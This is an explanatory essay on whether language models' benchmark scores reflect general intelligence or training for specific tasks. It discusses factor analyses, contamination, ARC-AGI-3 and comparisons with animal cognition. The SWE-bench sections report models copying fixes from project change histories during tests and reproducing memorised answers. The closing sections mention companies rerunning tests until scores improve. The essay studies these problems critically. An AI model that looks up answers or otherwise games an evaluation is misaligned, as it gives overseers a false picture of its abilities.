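Later psychologists suggested that abilities begin separately and help each other develop. For example, a child who reads well can learn more mathematics from a textbook. A general factor could therefore also come from this kind of transfer, without a single underlying ability.

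Spearman's explanation, applied to language models, would be that they have one method of solving problems and some models have a better version of it. Thomson's would be that the tests draw on overlapping collections of facts and procedures. Krakauer notes that the correlations could also come simply from newer models being better at everything. We can't tell from the percentage of variance which of these explanations is right.

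### The factor in larger samples

Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, analysed 591 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share them. Scores on all 12 tests were positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 66% of the variance. They had expected separate factors for reasoning, knowledge, reading and mathematics beneath the general one, but found only a weaker factor that combined knowledge and reading.

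Part of the general factor's strength comes from the choice of tests. Nine of the 12 consisted of MMLU questions, so a model good at answering multiple-choice questions would have had an advantage on all nine. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that this skill accounted for most of the newer models' lead on MMLU. Long tests also contain less random error, which raises correlations. When Ilić and Gignac used only the six shortest tests, the average correlation fell to 0.63. This is still higher than the 0.55 to 0.60 typical of the verbal parts of a standard human intelligence test, so test length and verbal content probably don't fully explain the difference from people.

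The 591 models in the sample also vary less than 591 independently trained models would. Many models on Hugging Face are modified copies of a few pretrained ones, and a copy inherits the original's strengths and weaknesses on every test. Ilić and Gignac removed most of the near-duplicates from an initial set of 3,862 models, partly by comparing names, but related models probably remained.

Ilić and Gignac asked whether their factor represented intelligence or achievement, meaning expertise acquired through training, and left the question open. An intelligence test should be new to whoever takes it, and it is hard to know what is new to a model trained on much of the internet. They describe a challenge that the psychologist Douglas Detterman proposed in 2011, after IBM's Watson computer beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, in which experts on human intelligence would write a new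 set of tests for the machine. In the harder version, the developers couldn't give the machine any data or methods for these tests afterwards.

Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) used a wider range of benchmarks in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*. They found a single factor that accounted for 75% of the variance in the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks. These included tests of using a command line and answering questions about long documents, as well as mathematics and science. All ten were closely related to the factor, so it evidently covers more than exam questions. But the benchmarks also test skills that developers want their models to have and would train them for.

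### Whether the factor has weakened

Some of the correlation comes from comparing old models with new ones. To remove this effect, Krakauer fitted a straight line to the scores on each test by release date, then analysed how far each model's score was above or below the line. The first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. A model that scores above the line on one test therefore usually scores above the line on the others. But models released in the same month can still differ greatly in size and training budget, and this adjustment doesn't remove the effect of those differences.

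Krakauer also divided the models into four periods and repeated the analysis in each, using four of the tests:

| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

He suggests that developers at first all trained larger networks on more text, which improved every ability together. They then began to specialise, for example by training models on code or to reason at length. The last period includes the reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek-R1.

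Krakauer calls statistical conclusions from such small samples provisional, and his figure of 64% for the last period rests on only four models. With four models and normally distributed scores, two unrelated tests are as likely to correlate at 0.9 as at 0. When he shuffled the scores of the seven models in the third period to see what chance alone would produce, the first component reached 64% about one time in twenty. Chance would produce such a figure much more often with four models, so the 64% is very weak evidence of how strong the factor was after reasoning models arrived.

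The fall from 92% to 80% rests on slightly more data, but it may not mean that models became more specialised, because correlations also fall when the models in a group are more alike. Suppose models differ in general level with a standard deviation of 10 points, and each test adds independent variation with a standard deviation of 3 points. The correlation between two tests is then 100/(100 + 9), or about 0.92, and the first component of four tests accounts for 94% of the variance. If a later group differs in general level by only 3 points, the correlation is 9/(9 + 9) = 0.5 and the first component accounts for about 63%. The tests depend on general level as much as before, but the models are closer together. Models are especially likely to be close together when many of them are near the maximum score on a test.

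Krakauer's evidence for trade-offs between skills has a similar problem. He removed the first component from the scores on the original five tests and correlated what was left. Seven of the ten correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24, and he concludes that models gain some abilities at the expense of others. But the first component weights the five tests nearly equally, so what is left of each model's scores adds up to about zero. A model that is above its own general level on one test must be below it on another. Five quantities that add up to zero and vary by similar amounts have an average correlation of about −0.25, so Krakauer would have found an average close to −0.24 even if there were no trade-offs between skills.

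The two correlations that clearly stayed positive were between MATH and GPQA Diamond and between GSM8K and HumanEval. The first pair consists of hard problems in mathematics and science, and the second of school arithmetic and short programs. This suggests that models differ somewhat in what they are good at, even though their general level explains most of the variation.

### A dimension that separates developers

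Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, publishes an index that combines many benchmarks into one measure of capability. Its *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* analysed the scores behind this index and found that the first component accounted for about half the variance, much less than Krakauer's 90%. One likely reason is that the tests were more varied and included playing games, understanding video and operating a computer.

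A second component was only borderline significant when compared with random data. It gave positive weights to tasks in which a model acts as an agent, such as operating a computer, and negative weights to two visual tests and very hard mathematics. A colleague to whom the analyst showed the weights said, "it's Claude". The five highest-scoring models on this component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest-scoring were all from OpenAI.

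The result fits what people generally believed about the companies' priorities. Anthropic had concentrated on programming agents, and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. If skill at agentic work transferred fully to mathematics, Claude should have been equally strong at both. Epoch AI treats this as a small piece of evidence that transfer has limits.

Epoch AI's analysis uses many different tests and supports Krakauer's finding of one dominant dimension, although the data overlap because he took some GPQA Diamond scores from Epoch AI. The two analyses don't agree on the second dimension, which in Krakauer's data separates GSM8K and HumanEval from MATH and GPQA Diamond. Epoch AI estimated many missing scores from the five most similar models. This could exaggerate the dominant dimension, since it assumes that models with similar scores on some tests would have similar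 scores on others.

### Why both accounts predict a strong factor

The general-ability account predicts a strong general factor, because better models have more of an ability that helps with everything. But the training-target account can explain it too. Suppose practice on one task never helps with another, and every tenfold increase in spending on a task adds 20 points. Three developers spend $1 million, $10 million and $100 million on each of five tasks, and their models score 20, 40 and 60 on every test. The tests correlate perfectly and the general factor accounts for 100% of the variance, even without any transfer between tasks. If one developer then spends more on programming and less on vision, a small second dimension appears, similar to the one that separates Claude from OpenAI's models.

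Real developers have reasons to improve many skills at once. Customers want one model that can do many things, and companies advertise new models with scores on many benchmarks. Google reported results on 19 when it released Gemini 3. Pretraining also improves many skills at once, because a larger collection of web text usually contains more law, mathematics and code, and the companies' collections overlap.

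Epoch AI describes two imaginary worlds in which benchmark scores would look much the same. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability controls performance on apparently unrelated tasks, and developers can only improve that ability. In the "contingent" world, each ability needs separate work, and developers do all of it because customers want every ability.

Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. If the correlations came mainly from transfer between similar tasks, we might expect a larger gap. The small gap could mean that models have one very general ability, or that they differ mainly in budget and release date. Epoch AI warns that a wide range of release dates raises correlations, since a model from 2019 will score below one from 2025 on almost any test.

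A strong general factor rules out the view that each developer's model is a narrow specialist, with one good only at law and another only at code, but few people on either side of the dispute hold that view.

Another approach is to measure abilities without comparing models with each other. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) object that statistical factors depend heavily on which models and benchmarks researchers choose. They used a language model to rate 16,108 questions on 18 scales, including logical reasoning, several kinds of knowledge and understanding other minds. They then estimated a model's ability on each scale from how well it did as the demands rose. A model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales should fail a question that demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, because its second ability is too low.

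Across 15 models, knowledge depended mostly on the model's size, while reasoning improved with training to work through problems step by step. If a single ability produced all the scores, a change that improved one scale should have improved the others about as much. Zhou and colleagues' results therefore count against the simplest version of Spearman's explanation for language models. They don't show that transfer is low, because separate abilities can each help with many tasks.

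### Correlations with tasks nobody trained for

The most useful correlation would be between the general factor and scores on a task that no developer had trained a model to do. Models with high general scores should do much better on such a task than models with low ones if capability comes from general intelligence, but hardly better if it comes from task-specific training. Differences in budget would no longer confound the result, because none of the money would have gone into practising the task. If models with larger budgets still scored better, their advantage would be transfer from training on other tasks.

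The existing studies provide little evidence on whether academic and professional skills improve together with skills that people share with other animals, such as finding their way around or keeping track of objects. This is partly because the studies mostly use tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. None of Ilić and Gignac's 12 tests measured spatial ability or short-term memory, for example. A general factor found in such tests shows only that academic and professional skills improve together.

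Haznitrama and colleagues came somewhat closer by adapting three tests that psychologists use with people:

- Raven's matrices, in which the model has to find the missing item in a grid of patterns
- a search for tokens hidden in boxes, in which it should avoid opening boxes it already knows are empty
- a card-sorting game with an unstated rule that changes without warning

They left these out of the factor analysis of 156 models. They gave them to ten models and compared each model's results with its average on 11 standard benchmarks. The combined score correlated with this average at 0.86, but the score on matrices presented as images correlated at only 0.09.

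The correlation of 0.09 could count against a very general ability, but ten models are too few to be sure, since a true correlation anywhere between about −0.6 and 0.7 would be compatible with it. The ranking of the models is still surprising, because Qwen3-VL-235B solved about 49% of the image matrices and GPT-5 only about 28%. Guessing would give 12.5%, and people in an earlier study averaged 81%. Qwen may be better at reading such images, or it may have been trained on similar puzzles, since these came from a public dataset. Scores on the image matrices also correlated at 0.87 with scores on ARC-AGI-2, one of Chollet's puzzle tests, but that figure comes from six models and falls to about 0.65 without Gemini 3 Pro.

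The box search shows how much the form of a test can affect scores. In the easier text version, every model scored at least 95%. In the easier image version, scores ranged from 0% to 100%, and some of the weaker models kept choosing boxes that didn't exist. The 11 people who took the test did about equally well with text and images. Only GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro tended to have difficulty with the same versions of the tests as people did. The other models may have misread the images rather than lost track of the boxes, so a low score isn't clear evidence that a model couldn't keep track of them.

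Epoch AI proposes testing this more directly by finding an unusual benchmark that models haven't seen and checking whether scores on it correlate with general capability. It is hard to know what is unusual for a model whose training data are secret. Epoch AI also suspects that benchmarks attract more attention when the best models do badly on them, which would make the well-known examples unrepresentative. Researchers could reduce this problem by choosing a varied set of tasks in advance and publishing every result. They could also test models that developers finished before anyone had proposed the tasks. This would rule out deliberate training for the tasks, but the pretraining text could still contain similar material.

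Researchers would need to report how much success at an unpractised task improved, as well as how closely it correlated with benchmark scores. If average scores on standard benchmarks rose from 20% to 90% over a series of models while success at the unpractised task rose steadily from 10% to 12%, the correlation could be close to 1, but very little ability would have transferred. The general-ability account would have much stronger support if success at the unpractised task rose from 10% to 70%.

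## Scores on well-known benchmarks and on tests built to be new

How much a benchmark score shows about transfer depends on what the model was trained on. A benchmark may contain questions from the model's training data, new questions of a type it was trained on, or a type of task it was never trained on. Only the third type can clearly distinguish the training-target account from the general-ability account, because both predict high scores on the first two.

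### Questions that models have already seen

Contamination can easily happen by accident. Researchers put a benchmark on the web, a developer collects web text for training, and the model learns the answers along with the rest of the text. Suppose a model can work out the answers to 60% of a benchmark's questions and has also memorised a random quarter of all the answers. It will score 70%, because it has memorised the answers to a quarter of the 40% it couldn't work out.

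SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI published in 2024, has 500 programming tasks. Each is based on a problem that someone reported in one of 12 public Python projects and the project's programmers later fixed. The model receives the report and the code from before the fix. Its solution counts as correct if it passes hidden tests, including those written for the original fix.

The best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months when OpenAI checked whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. Some tests required details that the problem report didn't mention,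 such as a function named exactly "get_annotation". Others checked for features that the report left out.

That makes about 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. If the other tasks are sound, a model that solved all of them and none of the flawed ones would score about 84%. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of these required a setting called "edit_only", which wasn't in the problem report. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that the project had added this setting around version 4.1.

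OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns, to find out what they had memorized. All three reproduced fixes or exact details for some tasks. Given only a task's identification number, Gemini 3 Flash produced much of the problem report and the corrected line of code. OpenAI published examples but didn't count how many of the 500 tasks each model had memorized, so nobody can correct the scores for contamination.

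OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later retracted the recommendation. The best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and human engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). An independent audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable. The audit's figures may be lower partly because OpenAI also counted tasks whose tests let incomplete solutions pass.

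If 30% of the tasks were impossible, no model could legitimately score above 70%. The score of 80.3% therefore suggests that models passed many of these tasks, either because the tests were weak or because the models had some information about the expected solutions.

Models can also look up answers during a test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories. According to Hyrax (2026), the coding company Cursor found that Claude Opus 4.8 had looked up the fix for 63% of the tasks it solved. When Cursor blocked access to the histories and restricted the internet, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The model had looked up fixes for about 55% of all tasks but lost only 14 points, so it could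 apparently solve about three-quarters of those tasks without looking up the fix.

Cursor's result shows why contamination is poor evidence for the training-target account. A model that remembers or copies a solution may also be able to work it out, so finding that it had seen the questions doesn't show that it lacks general ability. High scores on those questions don't establish general ability either.

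### New questions of a familiar kind

Private questions largely solve the problem of memorised answers. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt its index of model capability so that 60% came from tests with private questions or unpublished answers. The best model's lead over the best open-weights model (one whose parameters anyone can download) grew from 3 points to 12. Open-weights models may have benefited more from training aimed at public tests, but the company also changed the mix of tasks, which could have widened the gap.

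Claude Opus 5.5 led the new index with 58 points. Claude Fable 5.2 led in November with 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Scores can evidently still rise quickly when most of the questions are private. But the index mainly tests coding, science and office work, and developers can still train on other tasks of the same kinds. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that such training can account for most of one model's lead over another.

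FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of difficult mathematics problems, shows how much models can improve on new questions in a subject that developers care about. Its hardest part, Tier 4, contains research-level problems whose answers a program can check. QbitAI, a Chinese technology outlet, reports that the best model scored about 5% when Epoch AI launched Tier 4 in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 97.6%. Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don't Tell the Whole Story* also gives this figure.

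The two scores come from different versions of the test. In June 2026 Epoch AI published a corrected version of FrontierMath after finding errors in 42% of the problems across all tiers. Tier 4 shrank from 50 problems to 43. The scoring program may therefore have rejected some correct answers in 2025. But even if errors had lowered the best model's score at launch by 42 points, they would explain less than half of the rise.

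OpenAI also paid for the original FrontierMath problems. Epoch AI acknowledged in January 2025 that OpenAI had access to many of them, apart from a held-back set. FrontierMath is therefore less secret than it first appears, though this access doesn't mean that OpenAI trained on the problems.

An unsolved problem is a better safeguard, because there is no solution to leak. One popular source is mathematician Thomas Bloom's online list of more than 1,000 problems posed by Paul Erdős. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. Bloom replied that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution, and that GPT-5 had found the solutions in existing papers. AI systems have since produced new proofs for some of the problems, but each claim still requires a literature search to check that the proof is new.

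If a problem really was unsolved, a correct proof rules out simple recall but not specialisation in mathematics. A chess program regularly finds good moves in positions nobody has reached before, even though it can only play chess. Similarly, a model trained heavily on mathematics could combine familiar techniques in a new way without being able to do much else. Proofs in many branches of mathematics would show transfer within the subject, but they would be weak evidence that the model could track objects or run errands.

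A model's performance can vary widely between subjects. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, a predecessor of Astra, solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about whether loops in a certain kind of network can cover every link exactly twice. In the same period, the model scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of puzzle games that people can learn in minutes.

OpenAI released far more mathematics in October 2026, when it published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many include proofs in Lean, a language in which software can verify every step. OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors, so the collection as a whole remains unverified. Even when a result has a Lean proof, mathematicians still have to judge whether the statement proved in Lean matches the claim in the manuscript, and whether the result is new and interesting.

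### ARC puzzles and what happened to them

In Chollet's original ARC-AGI test, from 2019, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. In an invented example, each input contains several blue outlines, and in the output the closed ones are filled with yellow while those with a gap stay empty. The solver then has to produce the whole output grid for a new input. Each task has a different rule. Language models usually read the grids as numbers that stand for colours.

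For years, models did poorly on these puzzles with ordinary pretraining alone. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the private tasks, and the best competition entry in 2024 reached 53.5%. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the format but used harder rules. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, reported that the best commercial model scored 37.6% on it at the end of 2025. By July 2026, Anthropic's model had scored 97.5% on the first version and 90.4% on the second, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

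ARC Prize suspects that practice explains part of this rise. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how a developer could have a model invent similar puzzles, keep the solutions that a program can verify, and train on the reasoning that produced them. After millions of such puzzles, a private task may differ so little from one the model has practised that keeping the test questions secret offers little protection.

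The paper's direct evidence comes from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. While solving a task, the model referred to the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta. These are the standard ARC colours, but the prompt mentioned neither the colours nor the name of the test, so the model must have learned the convention from ARC material in its training data. That isn't very surprising, since public ARC tasks had been online since 2019, and it doesn't show that Google generated millions of practice puzzles.

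The 2025 competition better demonstrates what practice can achieve. The winning team trained a 4-billion-parameter model on artificial puzzles, let it train further during the test, and scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2. A model that small is unlikely to have had much general ability, so a moderately good ARC score evidently doesn't require it.

### How ARC-AGI-3 works

For the third version, ARC Prize set up a small game studio and replaced the static puzzles with 135 games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls or the goal. In one game, the player has to get through a maze with guards and moving patrols and find out by experiment what each of them does. The games use no words or cultural symbols, and later levels combine rules from earlier ones.

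ARC Prize also tried to make practice on the public games less useful. Only 25 games are public. The other 110 are harder and use mostly different rules, with 55 reserved for testing commercial models and 55 for competitions. According to ARC Prize, one competition winner noted that results on the public games poorly predicted results on the private leaderboard.

The score depends on how many actions a player uses. For each level it is

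(human actions / model's actions)²

where the human figure comes from a middle-ranking player among those who completed the level. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, their weights are 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15. A model that completes the first three levels with twice as many actions as the human gets 0.25 × 6/15, or 10%. If it completes all five at the same pace, it gets 25%, and if it also matches the human's efficiency, it gets 100%. A score of 10% therefore doesn't mean that a model understands a tenth of the games.

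The claim that people can solve 100% of the games means that at least two of the ten members of the public who tried each game completed every level. ARC Prize dropped games that did not meet this standard. OpenAI estimates from the records of the public games that the average tester would have scored 48%. The human baseline is more demanding than the average tester's performance because it leaves out people who gave up on a level.

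Scores rose very quickly after the launch in March 2026:

| Model | Date reported | Score on private games, standard test |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.5 | Spring 2026 | 0.43% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% |

The figure for Opus 4.6 comes from the paper's April revision. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* had reported a top score of 0.37%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, when the human standard was still the second-best of the ten players. The GPT-5.5 score is from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, which reports an even lower score of 0.18% for Opus 4.7.

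### The dispute over harnesses

Astra has a second score, 99.9%. The difference comes from the harness, the software that sets a model's tools, memory and number of attempts during a test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results with two harnesses. The standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes in its visible replies. The provider adapter harness uses the company's own memory features, which keep the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and summarise the conversation when it gets too long.

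OpenAI had complained about the standard harness before Astra came out. It explained in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that, with this harness, GPT-5.6 Sol lost its private reasoning after every action and had to work out the game again on the next turn. The harness also deleted the oldest moves once the record became too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

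Several outlets compared that 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%, but Opus 5 earned its score on the harder private games. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public set and 7.8% on the private one with the same harness. A similar mistake followed Astra's release. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two models had used different harnesses. The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which is still a large improvement.

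ARC Prize had a good reason to distrust harnesses. Researchers at Duke University built one after studying a few public games. The harness raised Opus 4.6's score on a variant of one game from 0% to 97.1%, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it. The researchers had supplied a strategy that suited some games, so the higher score partly measured the researchers' intelligence.

The provider adapter, by contrast, contains no advice about the games. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet accepts general settings of this kind if they are available to every customer and the tester discloses them. He rules out harnesses that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format.

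Memory seems to have raised Astra's score more than extra reasoning did. Astra scored 96.7% with the provider adapter and reasoning switched off, but 62.7% with the standard harness and maximum reasoning. Human testers could remember their earlier ideas between moves, so the adapter is arguably closer to how people played. ARC Prize still thinks a generally intelligent system should manage with its own notes, and it now publishes both results.

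Later results with other harnesses suggest that Astra was not the only model held back by poor memory. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 5 completed every level with a general-purpose harness. This is a vendor's report on its own product. Outsiders can normally test only on the public games, so the 99.95% score may not be comparable with the model's 30.2% on the private ones.

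The dispute also affects how we should read the launch scores. Some of the failure behind the 0.5% result may have come from forgetting rather than from an inability to work out new rules, so the result is weaker evidence than it first seemed that models couldn't learn an unfamiliar task. But the later rise from 0.5% to 62.7% must reflect some change in the models, because both scores used the standard harness.

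### General ability or the next training target

One interpretation is that the models became better at learning. The private games were new to them, and a memorised solution to one game would be of little use in another. With the provider adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. It also invented a compact notation for each game, such as "extend8 to3" for a change to one coloured mechanism. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* quotes ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, calling the model "a meaningful step change".

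In the spring, ARC Prize had written that language models "remain bound to task-specific training". It had also expected them to need far more actions than people even when they solved a game. Astra's result disproved the prediction about actions. Whether it also disproved the claim about training depends on what OpenAI trained Astra to do.

On the other reading, ARC-AGI-3 became the next test that developers trained their models for. Its format was public, and a company could generate thousands of similar games with automatic rewards, much as it could with grid puzzles. Companies were paying attention to the series, since ARC Prize had announced that five leading laboratories were sponsoring the third version. If evaluations inspire training tasks, as Sutskever remarked, we would expect companies to train this way, but his remark isn't evidence that any company trained for this test.

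Claude Opus 5 provides the best test of the two readings so far. Guanghan Ning tested it on Witness, his private set of interactive puzzles, and found a much smaller gain over Opus 4.8 than ARC Prize had found. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes two of his games. In one with common rules, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move. In another, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thought training on the genre would produce this pattern.

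Kamradt replied that one bad result on an unusual game could be an accident, and that Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 had improved on Witness more broadly, but by much less. The size of the difference is hard to interpret because ARC-AGI-3 squares efficiency. A model that goes from four times the human number of actions to twice the human number raises its score on a level from 6% to 25%. A test with another scoring rule could show a smaller gain from the same improvement.

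Anthropic hasn't explained how Opus 5 improved. The Decoder suggests that Anthropic could have targeted the benchmark, because Opus 5, unlike earlier models, was developed after the format became public. But ARC Prize released three sample games in July 2025, so developers of several weaker models could have practised too.

Astra's results on other tests also count somewhat against a large rise in general ability. TNW reports that Astra scored 61 on the Artificial Analysis index of the time, the same as the model it replaced. A higher score was possible, since Claude Fable 5.1 scored 66. Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, however, was eight times its predecessor's. A model that had become much better at everything should have gained on both tests. Few tasks in the index required a model to discover an unstated goal, so an improvement in exploring and remembering might mainly raise scores on games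 like those in ARC-AGI-3.

Both readings can be partly true. Practice on thousands of varied games could teach a model a general way to explore, form a hypothesis and test it that also works on private games that share no rules with the practice set. We would expect such a method to produce high scores on ARC-AGI-3, but we can't tell from those scores whether it also helps with tasks that aren't games.

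The speed at which models saturate benchmarks also fits both explanations. Models took about five years to make much progress on ARC-AGI-1 and about six months on ARC-AGI-3. Models may now learn faster, or companies may now produce practice material faster. ARC Prize calls Astra's result progress towards generalisation but not proof of general intelligence, because the benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals.

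### What a decisive test would need

To distinguish between the two accounts, a test would have to keep its format secret as well as its questions. Lukas Donkers, who helped to build the games, told Push to Talk in *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* that companies could train on the private games if they leaked. But a developer who knows only the format can already produce close substitutes. Secrecy is also hard to maintain after the first use, because testing a commercial model means sending the questions to its owner's servers. ARC Prize acknowledges a small risk that the games it uses to test commercial models will leak.

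Each model should therefore get one attempt, with the harness and settings fixed in advance. Astra's score on the standard harness ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on the reasoning setting, so a company that can try every setting and publish the best result has a considerable advantage. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, quoted by TNW, call rerunning a test under different conditions until the number improves "benchmaxxing". People taking the test should also get one attempt, with comparable chances to remember and take notes.

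The hardest requirement is that the model has not practiced that kind of task. A developer's assurance would help, but an outside audit of the training data would be much more convincing.

ARC-AGI-3 came fairly close to meeting these requirements when it launched, apart from the three sample games and the harness that made models forget. Researchers could still fix the harness problem by giving models from before March 2026 the memory features that Astra used and testing them on the private games. If those models scored close to Astra, most of the ability that had seemed missing would have been present before developers saw the full test. If they still scored near zero, the ability must have come from later training, and researchers would then need to find out how many games that training included.

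## Language models tested on what animals and infants can do

Psychologists have spent more than a century designing tests for animals and infants, who can't follow written instructions. Few of these tests resemble the work customers pay for language models to do, so developers have had little reason to train for them. A model that writes software should also manage problems that a crow or a six-year-old can solve if its capability comes from general intelligence, but should do badly on them if it comes from task-specific training. A model can also fail because it sees poorly or can't work the controls, and such failures are little evidence of whether its abilities transfer to new tasks.

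### Intuitive skills in animals

Many animals act as if they know basic facts about objects and places. They search for things that have gone out of sight, which suggests they understand that the things still exist. Psychologists call this understanding object permanence. Some animals seem to expect that an unsupported object will fall, or that food in a closed container will stay there. They take detours around barriers, remember where they have already looked, and learn from one or two experiences. A few species seem to know when they are unsure.

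In a 2011 study, Cinzia Chiandetti and Giorgio Vallortigara tested object permanence in newly hatched chicks. Each chick grew up alone with a small object, which it followed as if it were a companion. The researchers made the object disappear, then gave the chick a choice of two screens, only one of which was tall enough or wide enough to hide it. The chicks consistently chose that screen, even if they had never been able to touch the object.

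*The Animal-AI Environment* (Beyret, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2019) describes two other standard tests. In a radial maze, eight corridors lead out from a central platform, with food at the ends. A rat that remembers where it has been can enter all eight corridors in its first eight choices, while a rat choosing at random would enter about 5.3 different ones on average (8 × (1 − (7/8)⁸)). In a detour task, food lies inside a tube, and the animal has to go to the open end to get it. If the tube is transparent, the animal must resist reaching straight for the food.

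Judging one's own uncertainty is harder to test. *Chimps can do something that AI can't* (Flam, 2025) describes a study from that year at a sanctuary in Uganda. The study had five parts, each with 15 to 23 chimpanzees. A chimpanzee chose between two canisters that might contain a treat. Sometimes it could see the food through a window, and sometimes it only heard something rattle when a researcher shook the canister. The researchers then added, removed or changed some of the evidence and let the animal choose again. In one part, they revealed that the "fruit" in the window was only a picture. The chimpanzees discounted it and used weaker clues they remembered from earlier to find the food.

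An animal that trusted its eyes, or followed the strongest clue it had ever received, would have kept choosing the picture. The psychologist Alison Gopnik and the anthropologist Brian Hare, who commented on the study, think the chimpanzees showed metacognition, because they had to assess what they did and didn't know. Flam contrasts the chimpanzees with chatbots, which often give confident wrong answers because their training rewards confident guesses. That may well explain the overconfidence, but she doesn't describe testing a chatbot on the same problem, so the title of her column goes further than the evidence.

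### Ruling out simpler explanations

In 1904, many German experts believed that a horse called Clever Hans could do arithmetic. He answered questions by tapping a hoof, even when his trainer was away. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or when Hans couldn't see the questioner's face. The horse was evidently reading small changes in the questioner's expression to know when to stop tapping.

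Comparative psychologists now design experiments to catch such cases. Beyret and colleagues describe the usual conditions. The animal must already have the basic abilities and motivation the task requires, such as being able to move about and wanting food. Success must depend on the skill under study, so the experimenter must block or control for other ways to succeed, such as smelling the food in a maze.

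Even careful controls can miss an alternative explanation. A 2007 study found that infants preferred a puppet that had helped another puppet up a hill to one that had pushed it down. Its controls ruled out a simple preference for upward movement. In 2012 a second group noticed that the climbing puppet bounced at the top after the helper's push. When the group moved the bounce to the other scene, infants preferred the puppet that pushed the climber down. The first team disputed this in 2015, and in 2024 a replication in 37 laboratories found no significant preference for either puppet.

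The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell uses both cases in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, based on her lecture at NeurIPS 2025, a large machine-learning conference. She recommends six principles for testing AI systems:

- Be aware of your own tendency to see human qualities in animals and machines.
- Doubt every explanation, including your own, and design controls for the alternatives.
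- Vary the test to find out whether success is robust.
- Investigate how the system arrives at its answers.
- Distinguish competence, which is having an ability, from performance, which is showing it on a particular test.
- Study the errors, and take negative results seriously.

The distinction between competence and performance comes partly from research on infants. Babies younger than about nine months don't search for a toy hidden under a cloth, and Jean Piaget concluded from this that they lack object permanence. Many later researchers think that these babies know the toy is there but forget it, or can't coordinate the movements needed to reach it.

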